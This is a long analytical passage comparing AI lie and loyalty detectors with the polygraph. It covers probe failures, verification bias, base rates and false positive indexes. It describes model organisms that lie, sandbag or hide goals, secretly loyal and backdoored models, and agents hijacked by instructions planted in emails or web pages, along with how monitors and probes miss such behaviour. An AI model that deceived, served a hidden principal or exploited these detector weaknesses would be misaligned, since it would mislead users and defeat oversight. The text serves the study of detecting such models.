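von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models produce while playing a role. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model also answered the same questions as its normal self. The finished set contains 8,916 answers.

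At first, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after a prompt that described a character, and every true one came after "You are a helpful assistant," so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt came first. When the team put the true answers after the character's prompt as well, several probes scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the true answers as more dishonest than the false ones.

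To find out why, the team built three more tests, each separating truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the model's instructions made false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, a character privately held a false belief but was not told to express it. The third separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probes then scored "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

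Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on the obedience test. The exception scored 0.956 there but got every comparison wrong in the test about private beliefs. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
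| Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Probe trained on DolusChat, a large set of honest and dishonest chatbot answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, since an actor in the same role would not be. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its normal self, because the user gets the same wrong information either way. Someone who rejects that definition could say that a probe that doesn't flag the flat-earther is working properly. The obedience test is harder to dismiss because the model plays no character and gives a wrong answer to a sum it can do.

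The likely explanation is that models learn in training both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a probe can easily fail to separate the two. This could be a serious fault in a detector of secret loyalties, because a model that lies for its principal may be doing what its training rewarded, and a probe that partly measures obedience might score the lie as honest. The study did not test this, and following a rule about brackets is very different from serving a principal.

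The team's own probe did better because its training data included questions where the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so obeying the instructions no longer always meant answering truthfully. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on role-played answers is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters, only simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols.

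*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar result in a controlled game that separates the true answer from the one the model has to give. Probes trained only on cases where the model complied had AUROCs near zero when it deceived, meaning they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Probes trained on both cases scored 1.000. The activations contained the information needed, but the narrower training data was not enough for the probe to identify which part of it concerned truth.

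### Different kinds of lie

If a model represented all lies in the same way, a probe trained on one kind should detect the others. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and tested each on four other sets of lies. No one kind of training worked best on all four. With the shallower probes, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting lies about the model's identity, fabrications for deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, and omissions for false claims not to know something hazardous. Training on all three kinds together was never best. The study included no significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance.

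The most striking result came from false claims of ignorance, in which a model said it did not know the answer to a dangerous question that it had previously answered correctly. Five probe designs trained on other lies scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they consistently ranked these lies as more honest than the truthful answers. A probe trained on examples of the same kind scored about 0.95, which shows that the activations did distinguish the lies from the truth.

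Al Zami and colleagues found another problem with the same kind of test. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were statements of ignorance. A rule that flags every such statement, without using the activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916. One detector they tried, built by comparing a model's activations in roles that feign ignorance with those in honest roles, also flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false.

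They then tried to hold the wording constant by writing the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They used the difference in activations between the two sets as a detector. It distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got a much stronger result from a similar comparison. They asked two model organisms about a hidden goal that only one of them had, and both denied having it. Their probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Wording can't explain this, because the question and the structure of the transcripts were the same. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can respond to a conflict between what a model says and what it has learned about itself,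 but it doesn't show that a probe will do so for every kind of lie.

### From lying to allegiance

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some secret loyalties, because a loyal model may never say anything false. A human adviser can serve a politician by choosing which facts to mention and which plans to encourage. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not try to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. When Lamerton and Roger's models urged a user to take extreme action on a politician's behalf, the harm was in the encouragement, which is neither true nor false.

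Of the three kinds of lie, omission is probably the closest to what such an adviser does, but Moustafa and colleagues used omissions only for training. All their test sets consisted of false answers, so their results don't show whether a probe can catch a model that leaves something out.

An auditor could try to force a lie by asking the model whether it serves anyone. This works only if the auditor asks the right question and the model believes it has the loyalty. Even if the probe flags the answer, the auditor still has to find out why the model gave it. For example, probes have caught Chinese models in falsehoods about sensitive subjects, but an auditor could not tell from the score alone whether such a falsehood came from deliberate training to advance the government's interests, a company's efforts to obey the law, or censored source material.

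Another approach is to look for the principal instead of the lie, by checking how the model represents a particular person or state. But this can flag models that have no loyalty. For example, one model may have read thousands of articles about a senator, a second may also praise the senator, and a third may covertly slant its advice to help the senator win. Only the third is loyal, because its representation of the senator leads it to act on the senator's behalf. All three represent the senator in detail, so a probe that detects knowledge would flag all of them, and a probe that detects approval might flag the second as well as the third.

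Polygraph examiners face a similar difficulty. The Council imagined a suspect who owns an illegal pistol and reacts to every question about handguns, though he knows nothing about the murder weapon. Examiners who use the Test of Espionage and Sabotage report "significant responding" rather than deception, which is a more modest claim. 2vane's LoyalLens is meant to isolate loyalty by comparing a loyal model with a control whose training answers differ in only about 120 tokens, but the direction it finds for one principal doesn't work for another.

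### Can a test do without a theory?

The best reply is that a test can predict well even if nobody knows why it works. The Council accepted that psychologists have built useful tests purely by trial and error. Confidence in such a test should rest on a long record of correct results with people like those who will take it.

FIBS makes this reply more persuasive for probes than it was for the polygraph. Hollinsworth and colleagues had no detailed theory of how models represent lies, but their probes detected sabotage and most of the hidden goals.

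The Council gave two reasons why the reply isn't an adequate defense of the polygraph. First, existing knowledge raised specific doubts about certain people and situations, such as innocent examinees who fear a false accusation, and research had not resolved those doubts. Second, security screening had no suitable record to rely on, and probably never would, because nobody can assemble a large group of active spies and test them. Without a theory, a good result with mock thieves supports confidence only in tests of similar people in similar situations.

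Both reasons apply to probes. Some detectors with respectable scores were responding to obedience, which was discovered only when somebody tested cases where obedience and truth conflicted. Other such weaknesses remain unidentified. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special tests, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and the team does not know what.

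The missing record is also a problem because the models most like spies may be unlike the models in the experiments. A spy who serves out of conviction might feel none of the fear that an examiner looks for. Similarly, a model trained to treat its principal's interests as the right ones might give slanted advice without contradicting its beliefs.

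## Do laboratory scores hold in the field?

Most of the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy comes from mock crimes, which volunteers commit on an experimenter's instructions shortly before the test. A real suspect may face prison and may take the test long after the event, and an innocent suspect may be terrified. An agency that wants to use the polygraph needs to know how well it works on real suspects.

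### Mock crimes and mock spies

Higher stakes could make the polygraph more accurate, because guilty people have more to fear, or less accurate, because innocent people do too. The National Research Council found too little evidence to settle the question. Two earlier reviews had linked stronger motivation to higher accuracy, but both had limitations. Only one of the mock-crime experiments gave its subjects a stake that mattered outside the polygraph room, and that experiment was too small to be useful.

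The Council still thought laboratory scores probably overstated accuracy in the field, largely because new medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Developers try them on people who clearly have the disease or clearly don't, and expert technicians handle the samples. Ordinary clinics see milder cases and patients with other illnesses. Polygraph experiments have similar advantages, since guilt is clear-cut, conditions are uniform, and examiners are usually better trained than those in the field.

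Screening experiments are even further from real use. Some volunteers commit an assigned transgression, and everyone involved knows that any lie will be about something staged. Real employees may be unsure how to answer a broad question honestly, and the Council expected this uncertainty to make real screening less accurate than the experiments.

The US Defense Department's polygraph institute ran three studies of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the Energy Department's main screening test. In the one study that met the Council's minimum standards, the test had an AUROC of 0.90. It caught about 85% of guilty volunteers and flagged about 22% of innocent ones.

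All three studies had a flaw that made the test look better than it was. Guilty volunteers were told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so an examiner who got no confession knew that the result was probably a mistake. The examiner then questioned the innocent volunteer further, partly to find another explanation for the reaction, and the researchers removed some volunteers from the study because of these explanations. Nobody looked for reasons to remove guilty volunteers who had failed. If 30 of 100 innocent volunteers fail and the researchers remove ten of those 30, they will report a false positive rate of 22% (20 of 90) instead of 30%.

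In several screening experiments, examiners could also tell liars from truthful people better than chance but could not reliably tell which question a liar had lied about. In a real programme, this could lead an examiner to press a spy on the wrong subject, hear a confession to something minor and close the matter.

The Council found only one study of real screening, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The tests had an AUROC of 0.81, but the questions concerned past convictions, bankruptcies and marijuana, and the study did not meet the minimum standards.

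### Why field studies look good

Seven studies of real criminal investigations did meet those standards. Researchers took polygraph charts from case files and compared the results with later confessions or other apparently definitive evidence. The studies covered 582 tests in total, with 25 to 122 in each. AUROCs ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89, which is statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory median of 0.86.

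The Council did not accept these figures as evidence that laboratory accuracy holds up in the field, because of how cases got into the studies. A researcher can score a test only if someone has established the truth, often through a confession. A failed polygraph test makes a confession more likely, because police press harder and the suspect may think that denial is hopeless. Guilty suspects who fail are therefore more likely to end up in the study than guilty suspects who pass, a problem medical researchers call verification bias.

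The Council gave an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail confess, and 10% of those who pass, the confessions confirm 60 cases from the first group and 10 from the second. The test seems to have caught 60 out of 70 guilty suspects, or 86%, when it caught 200 out of 300, or 67%.

More generally, let s be the true sensitivity, and suppose that guilty suspects who fail are r times as likely to confess as those who pass. The sensitivity among confirmed cases is then

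rs / (rs + 1 − s).

If r is 1, this equals s and there is no bias. If r is 3, as in the example, a test that catches 50% of guilty suspects will seem to catch 75%.

Field examiners also usually know something about the case before they begin, so their suspicions can affect a suspect's reactions. Having someone else score the chart later does not remove this effect, because the chart already records those reactions.

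Experiments in real testing programmes could avoid some of these problems, but the Council found none in the literature on polygraph accuracy. Among other ideas, it suggested sending trained actors through real screening as job applicants, or showing examiners another person's chart instead of the examinee's to find out how much the chart contributes to their verdicts.

### A worthless test with a perfect record

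William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made an extreme version of the argument about confessions in 1991. In his hypothetical case, police investigate 800 crimes with a polygraph that is no better than a coin flip. Each crime has two suspects, one guilty and one innocent, and the examiner tests the guilty one first in half of the cases. If the first suspect fails, the examiner doesn't test the second. Only guilty suspects who fail the test confess, and 20% of them do.

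In the 400 cases where the examiner tests the guilty suspect first, 200 of those suspects fail. In the 400 cases where the examiner tests the innocent suspect first, 200 pass, so the examiner then tests the 200 guilty suspects in those cases, and 100 of them fail. Of the 300 guilty suspects who fail, 60 confess. Twenty of these confessions come from cases where the innocent suspect had already passed, so they also confirm those 20 passes were correct.

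| | Tests | Correct results | Wrong results | Correct results confirmed by a confession | Wrong results revealed by a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects | 600 | 300 | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Innocent suspects | 600 | 300 | 300 | 20 | 0 |

A researcher who studies only cases with a confession will find 80 results, all correct, and miss the 600 mistakes. Nobody confesses when a guilty suspect passes. If an innocent suspect fails first, the examiner never tests the guilty one, so no failed test prompts the guilty suspect to confess.

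### The reply from the polygraph's defenders

Charles Honts and Steven Thurber disputed nearly every premise of this argument in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They argued that many crimes have one suspect, or more than two, and that in their experience examiners commonly test the remaining suspects after one has failed. Innocent people sometimes confess, they wrote, and guilty people who passed may confess later as part of a plea bargain. Police can also establish guilt without a confession. They called the 20% confession rate arbitrary and cited a Defense Department programme that had reported relevant admissions after more than 90% of failed tests.

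The confession rate makes no difference to the result. At 90%, confessions would confirm 270 guilty results and 90 innocent ones, and all of them would still be correct. The objection about testing every suspect is much stronger. If examiners tested all 1,600 suspects, 400 guilty ones would fail and 80 would confess. Those confessions would clear 80 innocent suspects, about half of whom had failed. The test would still look perfect on guilty suspects, but its 50% accuracy on innocent ones would be visible.

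Honts and Thurber also reasoned that if confessions greatly inflated field results, field studies should report much higher accuracy than experiments. A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that they had presented at a conference that year found no detectable effect of setting (field or laboratory) or of how motivated the subjects were. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the polygraph could be less accurate in the field while confessions push the measured accuracy back up.

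A 1996 field study by Honts addresses the bias more directly. Accuracy was no higher in cases confirmed by confessions than in cases confirmed by physical evidence or witnesses. This is evidence against a large bias, but it isn't conclusive, because a failed test can also lead police to look harder for evidence against that person.

The third set of data came from 215 exonerations in cases that involved polygraph tests. Before trial, 23 of these innocent people had failed a test and 44 had passed one. Honts and Thurber argue that a coin-flip test would have failed at least as many as it passed. But 23 out of 67 is a false positive rate of 34%, which is still high. It may overstate the rate among innocent suspects in general, because failing a test could have helped to get some of these people convicted.

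These data are good evidence that the polygraph does better than chance. The Council never denied that, and its argument about confessions applies even if the test has some value. In its example, the test catches two thirds of guilty suspects but still appears far more accurate than it is.

The opposing review, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), examined the research published since the Council's report and concluded that its quality had changed little. They thought the report's conclusions still stood, namely that the comparison question test does better than chance but its error rate is unknown. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the report as evidence for 90% accuracy. Honts and Thurber do cite the Council's 0.89 as a sign of "extremely high performance" while dismissing the Council's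 low opinion of the research behind that figure as "arrogant".

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The American Polygraph Association represents examiners, whose work depends on confidence in the test, and Honts was an associate editor of the journal that published the reply. Iacono was a committed critic who had already called the test "biased against innocent individuals" in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001). Researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Utah had been arguing about the test in print since 1978.

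The Council was more worried about the agencies that paid for the research. The Defense Department's institute both trained examiners and sponsored studies of whether their methods worked. The Council heard, but did not investigate, allegations that agencies had suppressed findings or removed researchers whose results they disliked, mostly in the early 1990s. A crude comparison showed no clear difference between results from polygraph agencies and those from more independent researchers.

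The polygraph's accuracy in criminal investigations is therefore probably above chance and below the published figures, but nobody knows how far below.

### When is a model really deceiving someone?

Researchers who test AI lie detectors also need subjects whose guilt they can establish. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that there aren't enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. They identify three reasons why researchers may wrongly label a model's behaviour as strategic deception.

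Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets it outside. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test for this by changing the situation. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

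The model may also be playing a role. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and voice, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

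Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini wasn't lying. With less plausible characters, telling the model to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it drop the character.

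They considered five ways round these problems and found none of them sufficient:

- Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes.
- They could rely on the model's written reasoning, but this would count any deception the model doesn't write down as honesty.
- They could train a belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the training had worked.
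- They could study deception in ordinary use, but such cases usually have more possible explanations than a controlled test.
- They could hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones, but they can't check this without examples of strategic deception.

### Checking a model organism's beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve part of this problem in June 2026. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, so they didn't have to prove any further intention. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The creators of one wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming.

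To make their own 13 model organisms, the team wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour and had an ordinary model follow them while answering about 2,000 questions. Another AI model lightly edited the answers. The team then removed the instructions and trained the model on the questions and edited answers, including its written reasoning. When they tested the lie detectors, they discarded any answer whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief.

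A model could learn to write such reasoning without believing it, so the team also set tasks that didn't ask about the belief but should be affected by it. For example, the models that secretly "knew" the user's gender had to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Across such tasks, the models used the intended gender 60% of the time on average when built on one base model, and 78% when built on a newer one. An earlier model organism, meant to treat the user as a woman, had assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Even a model with a firm belief would not score 100%, because it could complete some of these tasks without using the belief.

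This is better evidence than earlier studies had, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it is circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a way to detect the lie, so their test can include only lies that some method already detects. Polygraph field studies that rely on confessions have much the same problem. This bias helped the AI judge and may also have helped the probes, though less directly, because the team did not choose cases based on whether a probe had caught them.

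### Lies that nobody asked for

Most experiments on AI lie detection tell the model to lie, much as a mock-crime experiment tells a volunteer to steal. In July 2026, three months before FIBS, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) compared such lies with ones the model told unprompted. The paper mainly studies whether a lie detector can help to train honest models, and reports the comparison in an appendix.

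Each test gave a model a job, some awkward information and a question from someone who ought to be told it. In one, the model's job was to coordinate food deliveries to refugee shelters, and the scenario stated that recent deliveries had contained only 60% of the promised supplies. For each scenario, the team obtained a truthful answer and a deceptive one from the same model. They usually added an instruction to deceive, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 271 of its 2,979 deceptive answers without one, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 122 of its 2,928.

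The detector was a linear probe that read the middle layer at the end of the answer. The team trained one version on the model's own answers and another on ready-made answers from people or other AI models. To keep differences between scenarios from affecting the comparison, they calculated a paired AUROC, the probability that the deceptive answer scores higher than the truthful answer in the same scenario. For instructed lies it was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies it was much lower:

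| Probe's training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Ready-made answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the team used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The ordinary AUROCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because more than 90% of the lies were told on instruction.

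Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many relied on omission or euphemism, and some were hardly lies. In one scenario, a religious leader asked about the safety of donated shipments after bombs disguised as religious artefacts had passed through the system undetected. The supposedly deceptive answer disclosed this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector scored both at 0.09. An AI judge had checked which answers were deceptive, so some of the detector's apparent failures may be labelling mistakes.

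A September study, *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), found a much smaller gap. It gave another 70-billion-parameter Llama model scenarios with an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on other spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones.

This AUROC was not paired, so the probe could have scored higher by recognising which scenarios led the model to lie. That probably explains little of the difference, because a probe that read the activations just before the answer began reached only 0.604. A more likely explanation is that the lies were clearer, since Luikham filtered the examples with an AI judge. The 0.918 was also the best result from several ways of training the probe on instructed lies. When trained on instructed lies to sort answers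 into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, the probe recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Together, the two studies suggest that probes trained on instructed lies can catch some spontaneous ones, but that their accuracy on instructed lies poorly predicts how many spontaneous ones they will catch. Training on spontaneous lies may help, if researchers can find enough of them and label them correctly.

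A detector can also become less accurate just because its new examples come from a different source, as medical tests do when ordinary clinics start using them. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset and set the threshold to catch 90% of lies, false positive rates were below 3% for all but the smallest models. When the probes were trained on a different set of lies, the rate exceeded 30% for Qwen models.

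### How far the comparison with mock crimes goes

Instructed lies and mock thefts both give researchers reliable labels, but the subject is only following instructions. A mock thief differs from a real one mainly in not fearing being caught. The AI studies give no reason to think that this fear matters for models. The problem in those studies is that a probe may learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself.

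AI researchers also have an advantage over people who study real suspects, because they can get a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question from the same model and score both without waiting for a confession. The July study used this comparison to find a weakness that didn't show in the overall score.

A secretly loyal model fits neither category in that study, because its lies are neither requested in the prompt nor spontaneous. Someone trained it to serve the principal. The closest evidence is therefore the June study's result for trained lies, which Apollo's probe detected barely better than chance. Even those model organisms were made by researchers for testing. Cooney and colleagues point out that there are no real examples of the cases that matter most, highly capable models that lie strategically about their goals. Detectors of secret loyalties thus have no field record,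 not even one as flawed as the polygraph's. Models that give censored answers do offer a more natural test than most.

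## What does a positive result mean when disloyalty is rare?

The share of flagged subjects who are guilty, known as the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common guilt is among those tested. Researchers therefore couldn't interpret a positive result from a detector's accuracy alone, even if they knew exactly how accurate it was in the field.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it expected of the polygraph in real screening. If the agency sets the threshold to catch 80% of spies, the test flags eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one flagged person in 200 is a spy. If the agency makes the test harder to fail, so that it flags only 41 people, 39 of them are loyal and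 eight of the ten spies pass.

The Council called the first kind of threshold "suspicious" and the second "friendly". With the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

The same test looks far better when police use it on criminal suspects. For comparison, the Council imagined 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty:

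| Guilty people caught | Spies and loyal employees flagged | Flagged employees who are spies | Guilty and innocent suspects flagged | Flagged suspects who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 and 1,598 | 0.5% | 4,000 and 800 | 83% |
| 50% | 5 and 340 | 1.4% | 2,500 and 170 | 94% |
| 20% | 2 and 39 | 4.9% | 1,000 and 19 | 98% |

The test is as accurate for employees as for suspects, and at the suspicious threshold it flags 16% of innocent people in both groups. But a positive result means less among employees because so few of them are spies. The test flags about 1,600 of the 9,990 loyal employees along with eight spies, compared with 800 of the 5,000 innocent suspects along with 4,000 guilty ones.

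### The false positive index

The Council summarised this problem with the false positive index, the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. Suppose an agency tests N people and the base rate is b, so that Nb of them are guilty and N(1 − b) are innocent. A test with sensitivity s flags sNb guilty people. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags fN(1 − b) innocent ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives

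false positive index = f(1 − b) / (s × b).

The positive predictive value is 1 / (1 + index).

The index is f/s multiplied by (1 − b)/b. The first factor depends on the test and its threshold, and the second depends only on the people tested. At the suspicious threshold, f/s is 0.16/0.80, or 0.2. Among the suspects, (1 − b)/b is 1, so the test flags one innocent person for every five guilty ones. Among the employees, (1 − b)/b is 999, so the test flags about 200 innocent people for every spy.

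The base rate can affect the index far more than the test's accuracy does. With a threshold that catches half the spies and a base rate of one in 1,000, the Council calculated an index of 545 for a test with an AUROC of 0.60, which is barely better than chance, and 70 for one with an AUROC of 0.90. The better test reduces the index about eightfold. Using either test on a group in which half the people are guilty would reduce its index about a thousandfold.

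Federal agencies seem to have coped by failing very few people. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people (3%) reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive in one set of counterintelligence tests. The Council calculated that a programme with so few positive results would catch 48% of serious violators if the polygraph's AUROC were 0.90, and 25% if it were 0.80. Stricter screening also has drawbacks. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers concerned effectively suspended, some for years.

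### A much better detector

A detector for AI models might be far more accurate than the polygraph. Suppose one catches 99% of disloyal models and flags only 1% of innocent ones. The table shows what would happen if an auditor used it on 10,000 models:

| Disloyal models among 10,000 | Disloyal models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Flagged models that are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
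| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has shown that a detector of secret loyalties can reach such accuracy, and nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The second row gives a rule of thumb. If a detector catches nearly every disloyal model and its false positive rate equals the base rate of disloyalty, about half its flags are false. A detector can be trusted on its own only if its false positive rate is well below the base rate.

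Few published tests come close to establishing that. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a detector on fine-tunes, which are existing models given further training. A script wrote a one-page summary of how the extra training had changed a model's weights, and a language model checked the summary for anything suspicious. The detector flagged 40 of 47 models with a backdoor that sent web requests to the wrong address, and 7 of 320 clean ones.

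The detector had a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 2.2%. If one fine-tune in 1,000 had a backdoor of the kind tested, the detector would raise about 26 false alarms for each backdoor it caught. The sample of clean models was large by the standards of this research, but the true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 4.07%, which would mean 48 false alarms for each backdoor caught. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

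Most evaluations include far more guilty subjects than an auditor would meet, which hides the problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving AI agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors on agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker in an email or web page. Such agents serve an outsider because of something they have just read, so they aren't secretly loyal. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one.

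Even that figure depended on which innocent sessions the detector was tested on. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that looked like attacks, the positive predictive value ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. An auditor with a different mix of innocent subjects will therefore get a different false positive rate.

AI judges that read only a model's answers involve the same trade-off between suspicious and friendly thresholds. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked several models to spot manipulative answers without telling them what kind to look for. OpenAI's o3 flagged 3% of clean answers and missed 52% of manipulative ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of manipulative answers but flagged 66% of clean ones. If one answer in 100 were manipulative, about 14% of o3's flags would be correct, against 1.5% of Claude's, even though o3 would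 miss far more of the manipulation.

### Models, fine-tunes or steps?

An agency that screens employees counts people, but an auditor of AI systems can count several different things. Only a few models are frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given time. If an auditor used the hypothetical detector to test five frontier models with no covert allegiance, the chance of any false alarm would be only about 5%.

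However, testing fewer models does not make a positive result more believable, because the number tested, N, cancels out of the false positive index. The Council made this point about a commission on FBI security, which wanted to limit polygraph tests to staff in the most sensitive posts to minimise the risk of false positives. The limit would reduce the total number of false positives, but not the chance that any one positive result was false. If one frontier model in 1,000 were disloyal, a flag on one of the five would still have only a 9% chance of being correct.

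The public can also download many thousands of fine-tunes. Screening 10,000 of them would produce about 100 false alarms, which a well-staffed team could probably investigate.

If a monitor checks every step an AI agent takes, even a false positive rate of 1%, the strict setting in the FAR.AI team's sabotage tests, would produce 10,000 false flags in a million innocent steps. False positives are a bigger problem if the monitor flags a whole session because of one step, as one released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested does. At the same 1% rate, with errors falling at random, a session of 100 innocent steps would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged.

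Disloyal acts may also be much rarer than disloyal models. Suppose one model in 1,000 is disloyal, and each disloyal model serves its principal in one conversation in 1,000. If all models are used equally, one conversation in a million is disloyal, and the hypothetical detector would flag about 10,000 innocent conversations for each disloyal one it caught.

An auditor could do better by adding up the flags for each model. Over a million conversations, an honest model would collect about 10,000 flags and the disloyal one about 10,980. If errors were random, the honest model's total would rarely differ from 10,000 by more than a few hundred, so the disloyal model would stand out. But this works only if every honest model has the same false positive rate. An honest model with an unusual writing style might have a rate of 1.1% and collect 11,000 flags, more than the disloyal one.

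### Why testing again may not help

Repeating a test can remove most false alarms if the errors in the second round are unrelated to those in the first. In the example with ten disloyal models among 10,000, the hypothetical detector flags about ten disloyal models and 100 innocent ones. If the auditor retests those 110 and the errors are unrelated, only about one innocent model will fail again, along with nearly all the disloyal ones, so about 91% of the models that fail both tests will be disloyal.

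But suppose half of the innocent models that failed the first test did so because of some lasting feature that will make them fail again. About 50 innocent models will then fail the second test, and only 16% of the models that fail twice will be disloyal. If all the innocent failures have lasting causes, the second test won't clear any of the innocent models that failed the first.

Polygraph examiners have the same difficulty, because an innocent person who reacts strongly to an accusation may react just as strongly the next day. The Council noted that tests must be independent to be combined, and that the simulated screening studies had rarely achieved this. It also warned that agreement between examiners can be misleading. Averaging the scores of examiners who work separately cancels out some individual mistakes, but examiners who see the previous scores will agree more and probably be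 less accurate. Detailed scoring rules can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy if the rules are wrong, since everyone then makes the same mistake.

Repetition didn't help Bulut's detector either. The language model reviewed 31 of the pages again under new labels and gave the same verdict on each, so an innocent model that failed once would probably fail again. Repeating a probe would be even less useful, because running the same text through the same model normally gives the same activations.

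A persistent error can have an ordinary cause. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a detector that compares a fine-tune's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tunes. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Khilar had previously measured false positives only on models trained in the usual way. Repeating the test would not have cleared these two models, but both passed once Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

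### How common is tampering?

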